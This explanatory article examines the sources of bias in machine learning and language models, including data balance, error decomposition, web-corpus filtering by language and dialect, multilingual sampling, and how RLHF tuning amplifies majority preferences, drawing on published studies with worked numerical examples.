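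Timnit Gebru, who by then co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected in a post preserved by the AI Incident Database: "You can’t just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Gebru's claim was about harms, a wider category than errors. A training set doesn't determine, for example, whether police should use face recognition or who gets to decide.

LeCun replied that he had never meant that data was the only cause. He listed five, which are reproduced in The Gradient, an online magazine that collected the exchange: the data, the features (the measurements a model receives), the model's architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. But he thought data had become the main cause, because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs instead of using features that engineers design. He thought the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category appears during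 training. Another researcher answered that this is also an algorithmic choice.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that the same data could produce different faces depending on the loss function, and a small example supports the general point. Suppose a blurred picture fits 70 light faces of brightness 0.8 and 30 dark faces of brightness 0.2. A model that minimises the average squared error will choose the mean, 0.62, which matches none of the faces. One that minimises the average absolute error will choose the median, 0.8, and produce a light face every time, although El Mhamdi expected absolute error to produce more Black faces. A model that picks at random among the faces that fit would produce a dark one 30% of the time.

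PULSE's developers also blamed unbalanced data. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they trained PULSE on a more diverse dataset, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. This result fits LeCun's diagnosis of this case, although errors remained.

Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that better data can't be the whole remedy, because real data are messy and developers can't foresee every feature that might lead to bias. Their choices about the model therefore matter too. Hooker's examples include how long to train the model and whether to use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Both choices can affect accuracy for under-represented groups. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, so it tends to lose patterns that only a few records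 show.

LeCun and Hooker disagree less than they seemed to in the argument online. Both accept that model choices can cause bias. They differ over how much those choices matter, which researchers can examine one system at a time.

### Splitting an error gap into its causes

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag split a group's average error into three parts:

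group's error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the information it has. Bias is the gap between that model's prediction and the average prediction of the developer's type of model over many possible training sets. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) gives these definitions in full. For squared error, the expected error is exactly the sum of the noise, the variance and the square of the bias. For yes-or-no answers, the terms need extra coefficients, because a model whose predictions change between training sets is sometimes right by accident.

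The gap in error between two groups is then the sum of the differences in noise, bias and variance. Suppose a model estimates blood pressure with an average squared error of 6 for group A and 14 for group B. Three different problems could produce that gap. The last column is based on the common rule of thumb that variance is inversely proportional to the number of records from the group.

| Group and problem | Noise | Bias | Variance | Error now | Error with ten times as many records from B |
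|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| B, too few records | 4 | 1 | 9 | 14 | 5.9 |
| B, a model that fits B badly | 4 | 9 | 1 | 14 | 13.1 |
| B, a missing measurement | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 13.1 |

More records close the gap only when variance causes it. If the model fits group B badly, the developer needs a different model, as Hooker's argument would suggest. If the noise differs, perhaps because the records leave out a drug that many people in group B take, the developer needs to find out whether each patient takes it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when noise differs between groups, a developer without new information can equalise the groups' expected errors only by adding bias or variance, which makes some predictions worse than they need to be.

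"The data" in the 2020 dispute covers at least two problems, too few records and too little information in each record. It can be hard to tell which one a system has. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers usually can't measure noise or bias directly, because nobody knows the best possible model, but they can estimate variance by retraining on different samples.

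Because the split measures error against the recorded label, it also can't detect the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found. With cost as the label, the hospital software would show little or no gap, however accurately anyone separated the three parts. Both sides of the dispute could cite this case, because the remedy was to change the data, as LeCun recommended, but the fault was a developer's decision about what the model should predict.

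### Whose records to add

When a shortage of records is the problem, a developer still has to decide how many to collect from each group. *Representation Matters* (2021), by Rolf and colleagues, approximates a group's error as a function of how much data comes from that group and how much there is in total:

group's error ≈ a / (records from the group)^p + b / (all records)^q + c

The first term falls only when the group's own records increase, while the second falls as records from any group are added, because some of what a model learns from one group carries over to others. The constant c is the error that remains no matter how much data there is. Developers have to estimate a, b, c, p and q for each group and task by training on different mixtures of data.

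Suppose a = 2, b = 1, c = 0.05 and both powers are ½, and that 400 of 10,000 records come from group B. Then B's error is:

2/√400 + 1/√10,000 + 0.05 = 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 16%

The developer can afford 1,200 more records. If they all come from group A, B's error falls only to 15.9%. If they keep the existing proportions, 48 of them come from B, and its error falls to 15.4%. If all 1,200 come from B, its error falls to 10.9%. The choice matters less when more of the learning carries over from one group to the other. With a = 0.4 and b = 10, B's error starts at 17% and falls to 16.4% with records from A or 15.4% with records from B.

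The formula also bears on whether a dataset should keep the proportions of its target population. Take the first set of constants for both groups, and suppose that B makes up 4% of users and the developer can have only 10,000 records in all. An extra record reduces error more in a small group than in a large one, so the lowest overall error comes from taking more than 4% of the records from B. The overall error is lowest when

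(records from B) / (records from A) = (0.04 / 0.96)^(2/3) ≈ 0.12

which means about 1,070 records from B. Its error falls from 16% to 12.1%, while A's rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the average over all users falls slightly, from 8.36% to 8.28%. In this example a dataset with exactly the right proportions is worse for group B and slightly worse overall.

Real systems don't always respond to balance this way. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a group's share of the training data is crucial in some cases and makes no difference in others. It proposes that the effect depends on how clearly the model's internal representations separate the groups, and finds support for this across several datasets and models. If a model represents two groups similarly, what it learns from one should carry over to the other. Developers could check how separate the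 groups are before paying for new data, although estimates for small groups are unreliable. The paper also warns that people could misuse such a test to justify not collecting data on marginalised groups.

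## Web text since 2019: whose languages and places it covers

Developers of large language models begin with whatever people have published on the web and discard most of it, seldom deciding how many records to collect from each group. Their usual source is Common Crawl, a foundation that copies web pages and lets anyone download the copies. In 2019 Google filtered one month's copy into the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which contains 365 million English documents. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what C4 contained and what the filters had removed. They also noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 60% of its training text from Common Crawl, after OpenAI had cut that material from 45 terabytes to 0.57.

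Making such a dataset usually takes five steps, and each can leave people out of the data. A crawler copies pages, a program estimates each page's language, another removes near-duplicates, filters discard text that they score as poor or offensive, and the developers choose how much of each language to include.

### Half the web, a fifth of the people

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026. Only about a fifth of the world's people speak it. Some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but very little text online. W3Techs (2026), a service that surveys websites, found that 49.7% of the sites whose language it could identify are in English, 6.1% in Spanish and 6.0% in German. Spanish has roughly four times as many speakers as German, so German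 has about four times as many websites per speaker.

These shares are approximate. In W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), German's share falls from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and returns to 5.9% by 2026. The use of German on the web is unlikely to have dropped and recovered that much, so the swing probably comes from a change in which sites the service counts. English peaked at 63.6% in 2022, and the same change may have inflated that figure.

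Writing in English doesn't guarantee a place in the data either. Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 of C4's pages were hosted and found 51.3% in the United States. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%. A business in Lagos may well rent a server in Virginia, so these figures overstate the gap, but server rental is unlikely to explain a ratio of more than 3,000 to 1 between the United States and Nigeria.

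The crawler also skews the text slightly toward English. According to Common Crawl, it has requested English content from websites, so a site available in several languages may return its English version.

### Guessing a page's language

A language detector that makes few mistakes can still fill the data for a language that is rare online with pages in other languages. Suppose 100 pages in a million are in that language. The detector finds all 100, but it gives the same label to 0.1% of the other pages, which is about 1,000. The collection then has about 1,100 pages, and 91% of them are in the wrong language.

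While building *FineWeb2*, a dataset of 5 billion non-English documents from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) found that text from a larger, related language sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's collection. By their measure, about a third of some 1,900 languages had contamination above 10%. They cleaned these collections with lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others.

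Text in a language that the detector has no label for is either lost or labeled as another language. Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, describes a detector that can identify 160 languages. Penedo and colleagues chose one that covers 1,880 of the more than 7,000 languages people speak.

The finished dataset has 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. For 70% of all the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model could learn a language's grammar from such text, but the text would include few examples of people using the language to haggle over a price or describe pain.

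Language detectors also remove English pages from places where people mix languages. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered 10.3 million websites that have a page about their owner, worked out a country for most of them, and ran ten common filters on their text. When they discarded the pages that scored lowest on one English detector, a page from Eastern Asia was 2.4 times as likely to be removed as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages included a translation, and others were in English but full of local names, which the detector classified as another language. Eastern Asian sites were often product catalogues, which score low wherever they come from, but pages from Asia still had the lowest scores on all four English detectors after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length.

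Removing duplicates seems to do less harm to particular groups. Penedo and colleagues trained separate models in nine languages, with and without duplicates removed, and found that the benefit varied a lot but wasn't clearly related to how much text a language had. Removing duplicates does change what a dataset represents, because a text copied by a thousand sites then counts only once. The researchers later restored some copies, giving most weight to documents whose number of duplicates suggested good quality, and this generally improved the models.

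### Blocklists and quality scores

C4's developers deleted every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues sorted the documents by dialect with a program trained on tweets, and found that this filter removed 42% of those in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Documents mentioning sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. Only about 31% of the deleted documents belonged to clusters of mainly sexual content, and others concerned medicine, science or law.

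The dialect figures are uncertain because they rely on a program's labels. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same program to find African American English in 12 datasets, then asked three native speakers to check over 1,000 of the C4 texts. Even among texts labeled with more than 90% confidence, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. So the blocklist removed far more of the text the program labels African American English, but it is unclear how much of that text was in the dialect.

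The blocklist also can't be the main reason for the shortage, because African American English made up only 0.11% of C4's documents before the blocklist was applied, by the program's count, and 0.07% after. In the other datasets that developers use or intend for general training, the share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters and found that 13 favoured mainstream white English, but they suspect that the choice of sources matters more, because everyday conversation rarely reaches the web as text. Web text in the dialect can also be a caricature of it. The native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some of these were corporate social media posts imitating it.

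Many later datasets use a quality score instead of or alongside a word list. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to separate random web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts, and favoured pages that resembled the second group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. With other factors equal, a doubling in local house prices was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and articles from an entirely urban county scored about seven points higher than those from an entirely rural one. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

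When a filter keeps very few pages, a modest difference between two groups' average scores can lead to a large difference in the share of pages kept from each. Suppose both groups' scores have the same bell-shaped spread, but one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. A cut-off that keeps 1.4% of the higher group's pages keeps only 0.6% of the lower group's, so a page from the higher group is more than twice as likely to be kept.

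The link with wealth may not hold between countries, since Lucy and colleagues found no significant relation between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. Nearly all the filters favoured pages by individuals, although the researchers had expected them to favour the polished text of organisations. Subject matter affected most quality scores more than place did. This is consistent with the results for school newspapers, where opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food.

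A high score is not evidence that a text is true. Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on about 17,600 articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets and found no difference in scores between the two groups. The filter therefore skews the dataset towards certain subjects and styles without reducing its factual errors.

Which people a filter removes also depends on the kind of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted the people named in samples of Common Crawl, of whom 21.5% were women. C4's word list removed a larger share of the women than of the men, but so few of either that, by the paper's figures, the women's share would fall only to 21.2%. A quality filter modelled on Reddit links removed over 40% of the men and about a third of the women, which would raise the women's share to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects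 women most, which is true of the filters for offensive text but not of the quality filters.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found that the same word list still flags sentences about some groups more often than others. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the share worth keeping may be lower in flagged text generally.

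Filters can also fail when they apply English rules to other languages. A rule about average word length that suits English will give wrong results for Chinese, whose words have fewer characters, and German, whose words have more. Penedo and colleagues set the thresholds separately for each language, and filtering then improved the models in all nine languages they tested.

### How often people write about things

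Even a perfect copy of the web would misrepresent the world, because people write about some things much more often than others. A language model learns these frequencies through its training objective. Suppose that a certain phrase continues with the word "murder" in a share p of the training text, and that the model gives that word a probability q. Training minimises the model's average loss:

loss = −p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

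Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

p / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q)

which is true only when q = p. The model does best by matching the frequency in the text, whatever the frequency in the world.

In a hypothetical town, heart disease causes 99 deaths for every murder. Newspapers print one notice for each death from heart disease and 200 articles about each murder. Even if every article is accurate, a model trained on this text would give murder as the cause of death about 67% of the time (200 of 299 mentions), when the true rate is 1%. A prompt that looks like an official table of deaths might get a much better answer, because the frequencies depend on context.

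In an open copy of a dataset of web pages linked from Reddit, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the websites accounted for 75% of the documents, and that the largest sources were mostly British and American news outlets. Anyone who publishes in bulk, including Chinese state media, can change how often something appears in the data.

Dodge and colleagues looked for this effect in a model trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that each named people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, which was the bad driver. The model tended to associate "Jewish" with positive answers and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The similar pattern in C4 suggests that the text caused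 the model's bias, but Dodge and colleagues couldn't show this because they didn't retrain the model on different text.

### Raising a small language's share

The standard repair for an unbalanced mixture is to sample each language in proportion to its share of the text raised to a power α between 0 and 1. If language i has a share s of the available text, then

share of training for language i = sᵢ^α / (sum of s^α over all languages)

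Many papers, including *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), write the power α as 1/τ and call τ the temperature. The mixture keeps the natural proportions when α = 1 and has the same amount of every language when α = 0.

If two languages make up 99% and 1% of the text and α = 0.3, their weights are 0.99^0.3 = 0.997 and 0.01^0.3 = 0.251. The smaller language's share becomes 0.251 / (0.997 + 0.251), or about 20%. Since the amount of text in that language hasn't grown, the model is trained on the same text about 20 times as often.

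| α | Small language's share of training | How often its text repeats, compared with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 3.9 times |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1 times |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | 20 times |
| 0 | 50% | 50 times |

This works like the pollsters' reweighting and has the same weakness. If the small language's text is mostly scripture, the model trains on the same scripture 20 times.

Developers often use the method cautiously. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a training mixture of eleven languages used in South-East Asia, in which English would have made up 94.3% of the words. A temperature of 1.21 (an α of about 0.83) lowered that share only to 89.7%. The aim was to match the English share of the training data for Llama 2, an earlier model from Meta.

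A stronger correction can improve a model in languages with little text but make it worse in those with the most. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares an α of 0.7 with one of 0.3 for a small multilingual model. It measures perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options among which the model is guessing, so lower is better. With the stronger correction, perplexity fell by 9% for the language with the least text and by 3% and 6% for two medium-sized ones, but rose by between 2% and 13% for the four largest. The developers decided against boosting the small languages because they cared more about the large ones.

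Repetition also stops helping at some point. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) reports earlier findings that too many repeats make a model memorise its text instead of learning general patterns from it, and that larger models reach this point after fewer repeats. The number of repeats depends on the length of training as well as on the mixture:

repeats = (language's share of training) × (total training text) / (language's available text)

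If a language has a billion words of text and makes up 20% of a 100-billion-word training run, each text is used 20 times. At the same share, a trillion-word run uses each text 200 times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) tested this trade-off with artificially limited amounts of German, French and Swahili. The best number of repeats rose steadily as training got longer, which eases the problem, but models got worse when texts were repeated more than that.

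### New text and translated text

The alternative to repeating text is finding more of it. In December 2024 Common Crawl began asking speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites, because English was overrepresented in its crawls. In an early count, Vaughan found 67 volunteers and over 4,700 new addresses. These are a tiny addition, even though the crawler can follow links from them to other pages. Common Crawl has also worked with language communities on *CommonLID* (2026), a test of how well detectors recognise 109 languages on real web pages. The test should make it easier to see which languages detectors fail to recognise.

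Other text exists only on paper. Surangika Ranathunga, a computer scientist at Massey University in New Zealand, works with colleagues to scan printed material in languages with little digital text, mine the web for more and generate synthetic text. Massey University's *AI speaks English* (2026) reports that after three years the team was about to release over 100,000 matching sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English. That is a large collection for these languages, though tiny compared with FineWeb2's 5 billion documents. Its main use is to train translation systems, which could then produce much more text.

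Web datasets contained machine translation long before developers added it on purpose. The website with the most text in C4 is a collection of patents. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, and the site machine-translates them. Some of the older patents were scans, so C4 contains errors from both the scanning software and the translation.

Translation changes the language of a text but not its subject. English translations of Japanese patents add Japanese inventions to an English dataset. Translating American web pages into Sinhala would give a model more Sinhala to learn from, but the pages would still be about American schools, laws and food. A developer who counted only words per language would see the gap between Sinhala and English narrow, even though the translations added no new people or places.

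### Can scale and transfer close the gap?

Optimists expect larger models to need less text in each language, because much of what a model learns in English carries over. There is good evidence that this learning carries over. *Mix, Don't Tune* trained models with up to 1.43 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on a limited supply of Arabic, and found that adding English text helped more than searching for better training settings. Arabic speakers can therefore benefit from a mixture that is mostly English, and a language's share of the training text is a poor guide to how well a model will handle it.

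But transfer has limits. The Gamayun developers found that the same amount of English produced a worse model when other languages shared the training, an effect called the curse of multilinguality. At least in small models, training on more languages can improve performance across them, but it also leaves less capacity for each. Larger models have more capacity, but their performance suffers after fewer repeats of scarce text. Training longer on a fixed supply of text in a small language means either repeating it more or reducing its share of the training data. Scale alone therefore does not remove the shortage, and Penedo and colleagues observe that models still do better in languages with plenty of text. Sparse text can also lead a model to give false answers.

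Transfer between languages may also carry over the viewpoint of the source language. Ranathunga describes an AI-written arithmetic problem for pupils in Sri Lanka in which a visitor from Britain brings a gift of Ceylon tea, which is Sri Lanka's own tea. The arithmetic in such a problem can be correct. More English text would probably improve the model's arithmetic, but it would do little to make the model start the story in Sri Lanka.

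## Tuning data since 2022: whose judgements it records

A pretrained model only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by tuning it on data that people produce for the purpose. There is far less of this data than web text, but it strongly affects how the model answers, so a few dozen people can have a lot of influence.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned from these rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The main model then answered 31,000 more prompts while an algorithm adjusted it towards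 answers that the reward model scored highly. A penalty limited how far it could move from the version trained on the example answers.

Tuning made GPT-3 more accurate. When a task supplied the source text, the tuned version, InstructGPT, made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the contractors who judged the answers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or South-East Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. OpenAI's researchers also influenced the data by writing the instructions and settling hard cases. The prompts came largely from customers on a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes an earlier OpenAI project, reported that the people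 judging answers were "more likely to be White and American".

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model had learned only these contractors' tastes. New contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. But both groups came from the same hiring firms, so the check can't show how well the model suits other kinds of people.

Some developers use a model as the judge. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, studied four open chat models, three of which had learned from GPT-4's comparisons instead of people's. Any consistent lean in GPT-4's judgements could pass to those models.

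### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose a question has no correct answer, and 70% of judges prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model gives each answer a score, and d is A's score minus B's. It turns this difference into a predicted chance that a judge will prefer A:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Fitting the reward model minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, but on the judges' choices, so the best prediction is again the frequency in the data, 0.7. That gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. So far the reward model has recorded the judges' split accurately.

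The distortion comes in the next step. Let s be the starting model's probability of giving A and q the tuned model's. Tuning maximises the average reward minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

drift = q × ln(q/s) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − s))

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

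q / (1 − q) = s / (1 − s) × e^(d/β) = s / (1 − s) × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of A become (7/3)^10, or about 4,784 to 1. The tuned model gives A 99.98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result and report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. From an even start, the tuned model would give A this often:

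| Judges who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

With no penalty, the model would always give the highest-scoring answer, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse. Starting from a model that favours B does little to prevent it. Even if the starting model gave A only 1% of the time, a 70% majority for A and a β of 0.1 would raise that to 98%.

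The calculation assumes that there are only two answers, that the reward model fits the judges' split exactly, that nobody rescales its scores and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real training departs from these assumptions, so the figures don't predict what any particular chatbot will do. The calculation still shows that a perfectly representative panel of judges would not be enough to make a model's answers representative.

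Amplification also makes sampling errors more serious. Suppose 45% of users prefer A, but the panel over-represents them, so 55% of its members prefer A. A poll of this panel would be off by ten points. With a β of 0.1, a model tuned on the panel's judgements gives A 88% of the time, while one tuned on a representative panel's judgements would give it 12% of the time. A lean that most judges share has a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if judges favour answers that agree with the user, the learned reward will favour agreement.

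Amplifying the majority can be useful when the minority is mistaken. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, judges disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this disagreement was random noise. If 30% of judges misread a question, a developer would not want 30% of the answers to reflect that misreading.

### Opinions before and after tuning

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whose views models express. It compares the probabilities that nine models gave to the answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls with the amount of probability that would have to move to make the answers match, and with how far it would have to move along the scale of options. For example, if people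 split evenly between the first two of four options and a model always picks the first, half the probability is one step out of place. The longest possible move is three steps, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

Every one of the 60 groups was closer to overall American opinion than any of the models was. OpenAI's tuned models matched it less well than its untuned ones. These are scores for davinci, an untuned model, and text-davinci-003, a tuned one:

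| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched all four groups less well, but the drop was smaller for liberals and the well-off, so it would be misleading to say simply that tuning moved the model towards them. The tuned model typically put over 99% of its probability on one option, while people in any group vary. For instance, it gave a probability of over 99% to approving of President Joe Biden, though Democrats' actual opinions were far less uniform. The calculation predicts this kind of collapse, but OpenAI hadn't published the tuning data that could confirm the cause.

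The contractors' backgrounds also explain only part of the mismatch. Almost none of InstructGPT's contractors were 65 or older, and the models matched that age group poorly, along with widowed people and those who often attend religious services. But the untuned models matched these groups poorly too. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match modestly, but the gaps between groups remained. All nine models are now several generations old, and a multiple-choice test may not reflect what a model says in conversation.

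Ryan and colleagues could isolate the effects of tuning better because they tested open models before and after it. In one test, a model read the transcript of a guessing game and had to name the secret word. Before tuning, accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point between American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Afterwards the gap was as large as 17.1 points. Training on example answers alone raised one model's accuracy by 29.3 points for Americans, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. The later training on comparisons had a much smaller effect.

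Most languages also benefited. Tülu 2 was supposedly an English model, but 13.1% of the example answers used to tune it were non-English, and its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. However, its data contained only 71 Bengali examples, and it got worse at finding answers in Bengali passages.

On 245 opinion questions, tuning moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Before tuning, Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion; afterwards, it was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The same comparison with Germany and Australia didn't change significantly.

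A skewed reward model doesn't always skew the model it trains. The reward model for Starling, a chat model, scored the United States above 99.4% of other countries on questions such as which has the best flag. Its country rankings were close to those of Americans in a 2023 Gallup poll. Yet Starling ranked countries much as its untuned version had. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the reward model's country rankings had little effect because tuning included few questions of this kind.

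### Dialect in reward models

A reward model can also make more mistakes when people write in a dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, before and after using software to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. Accuracy at picking the better answer fell by 4 percentage points on average after translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, a model correctly favoured refusing to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN when the request was in mainstream English, but favoured the answer that gave the PIN when the request was in the dialect.

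It is less clear whether reward models penalise the dialect itself. When Mire and colleagues compared scores for the two versions of each answer, all 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream English. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models gave higher scores to mainstream English, nine gave higher scores to the dialect and two showed no clear difference. The software's translations may have sounded unnatural, which would lower their scores regardless of dialect. However, the human-written texts weren't answers to prompts, which are what reward models normally score.

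Newer reward models don't consistently score the dialect lower either. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten of them reasoning problems in both forms of English, with the same correct answer for both versions. Eight scored the two versions differently, but the direction depended on the subject. On average, they scored mainstream English higher for problems about algorithms, and the dialect higher for logic and planning. The differences were small. Yang also found that nine untuned models predicted text in the dialect less well, so at least some of the disadvantage exists before any judge compares two answers.

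### Slanted example answers

In a 2026 experiment, politically lopsided tuning data mainly harmed the side it under-represented. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues trained a separate small model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates to answer policy questions as that candidate would. Each model first learned from arguments that a larger model had written, and then received a reward when its answer matched the candidate's own. They trained each model on 48 questions and tested it on 12 others.

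They then repeated the training with arguments slanted in one direction. Progressive arguments made the models of right-wing candidates much less accurate, and conservative arguments made the models of left-wing candidates less accurate. The later rewards, based on the candidates' real answers, did not undo the damage. Neither slant consistently improved the models of the side it favoured, perhaps because the balanced data already contained enough of that side's arguments. The experiment used only 18 candidates and machine-written arguments, so it can't show that this happens in commercial chatbots.

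The right-wing models were less accurate even with the balanced arguments. To see why, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every answer, which turned right-wing profiles into left-wing ones. Accuracy improved for the formerly right-wing candidates but stayed below the left-wing candidates' original accuracy. A lean in the starting model therefore can't explain the whole gap, and left-wing profiles may be easier to learn.

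### Models that stand in for voters

Some researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents, for example to estimate the views of people who don't answer polls. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, 2026) tested this on three American presidential elections. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model the profiles of real voters, including race, gender, age, education and ideology, and compared the models' predictions with the votes those people had reported.

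For 2020, both models were right about roughly 85% of voters, and their estimates of the overall Democratic share were off by 3.1 and 1.4 points. But both put the Democratic share among Native American voters about 14 points too high, though this figure is uncertain because it comes from only 89 people. The errors were within 5 points for Black and Hispanic voters, the groups that researchers most often check.

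The errors for gender were more consistent. In all three elections, Claude overstated how Republican men were, by 8.5 to 10.6 points, and how Democratic women were, so its gap between men and women was about three times the real one. Repetition reduces random error, but it didn't reduce this bias, because Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of voters.

A model can predict individuals well and still flatten groups in this way. Suppose 55% of women and 48% of men vote Democratic, and a model is given only each voter's gender. Its most accurate prediction is that every woman votes Democratic and every man votes Republican. This is right more often than guessing in proportion to the real shares, but it turns a 7-point gap into a 100-point gap. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude only a group label, it gave the same vote for the whole group in all 20 repetitions. Fuller profiles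 reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it, and the study doesn't show how much of it comes from tuning.

Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest gender error by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama, without making either significantly less accurate. But leaving out race raised the average error for racial groups by over 40%. An instruction not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community raised Claude's error for Native American voters from 12.4 to 25.8 points, apparently because the model then relied even more on the group label.

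### Varied judges, separate rewards and balanced answers

One way to reduce bias in preference data is to recruit more varied judges. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) lists uneven participation and judges' prejudices among the sources of this bias, which then passes into reward models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains feedback from 1,500 people in many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses, and focuses on subjects where people disagree. It links each rating to a profile of the rater, so developers can see who disagrees with whom. However, all the participants spoke English, and the majority's view can still crowd out the rest even when a panel is representative.

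Another approach is to learn separate rewards for different groups. *PAFO* (2026) reports that even reward models that adapt to each user predict the choices of people with unusual preferences less accurately, because these people supply little data. Its method trains a specialised reward model for each preference group, then merges what they have learned into one model. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) instead changes the later stage of tuning, scoring each answer relative to the rewards of its own preference group. These methods can protect a minority only if someone identifies the right groups. If a system simply maximises each group's reward with the usual penalty, a 70% majority within a group will also crowd out the other 30%.

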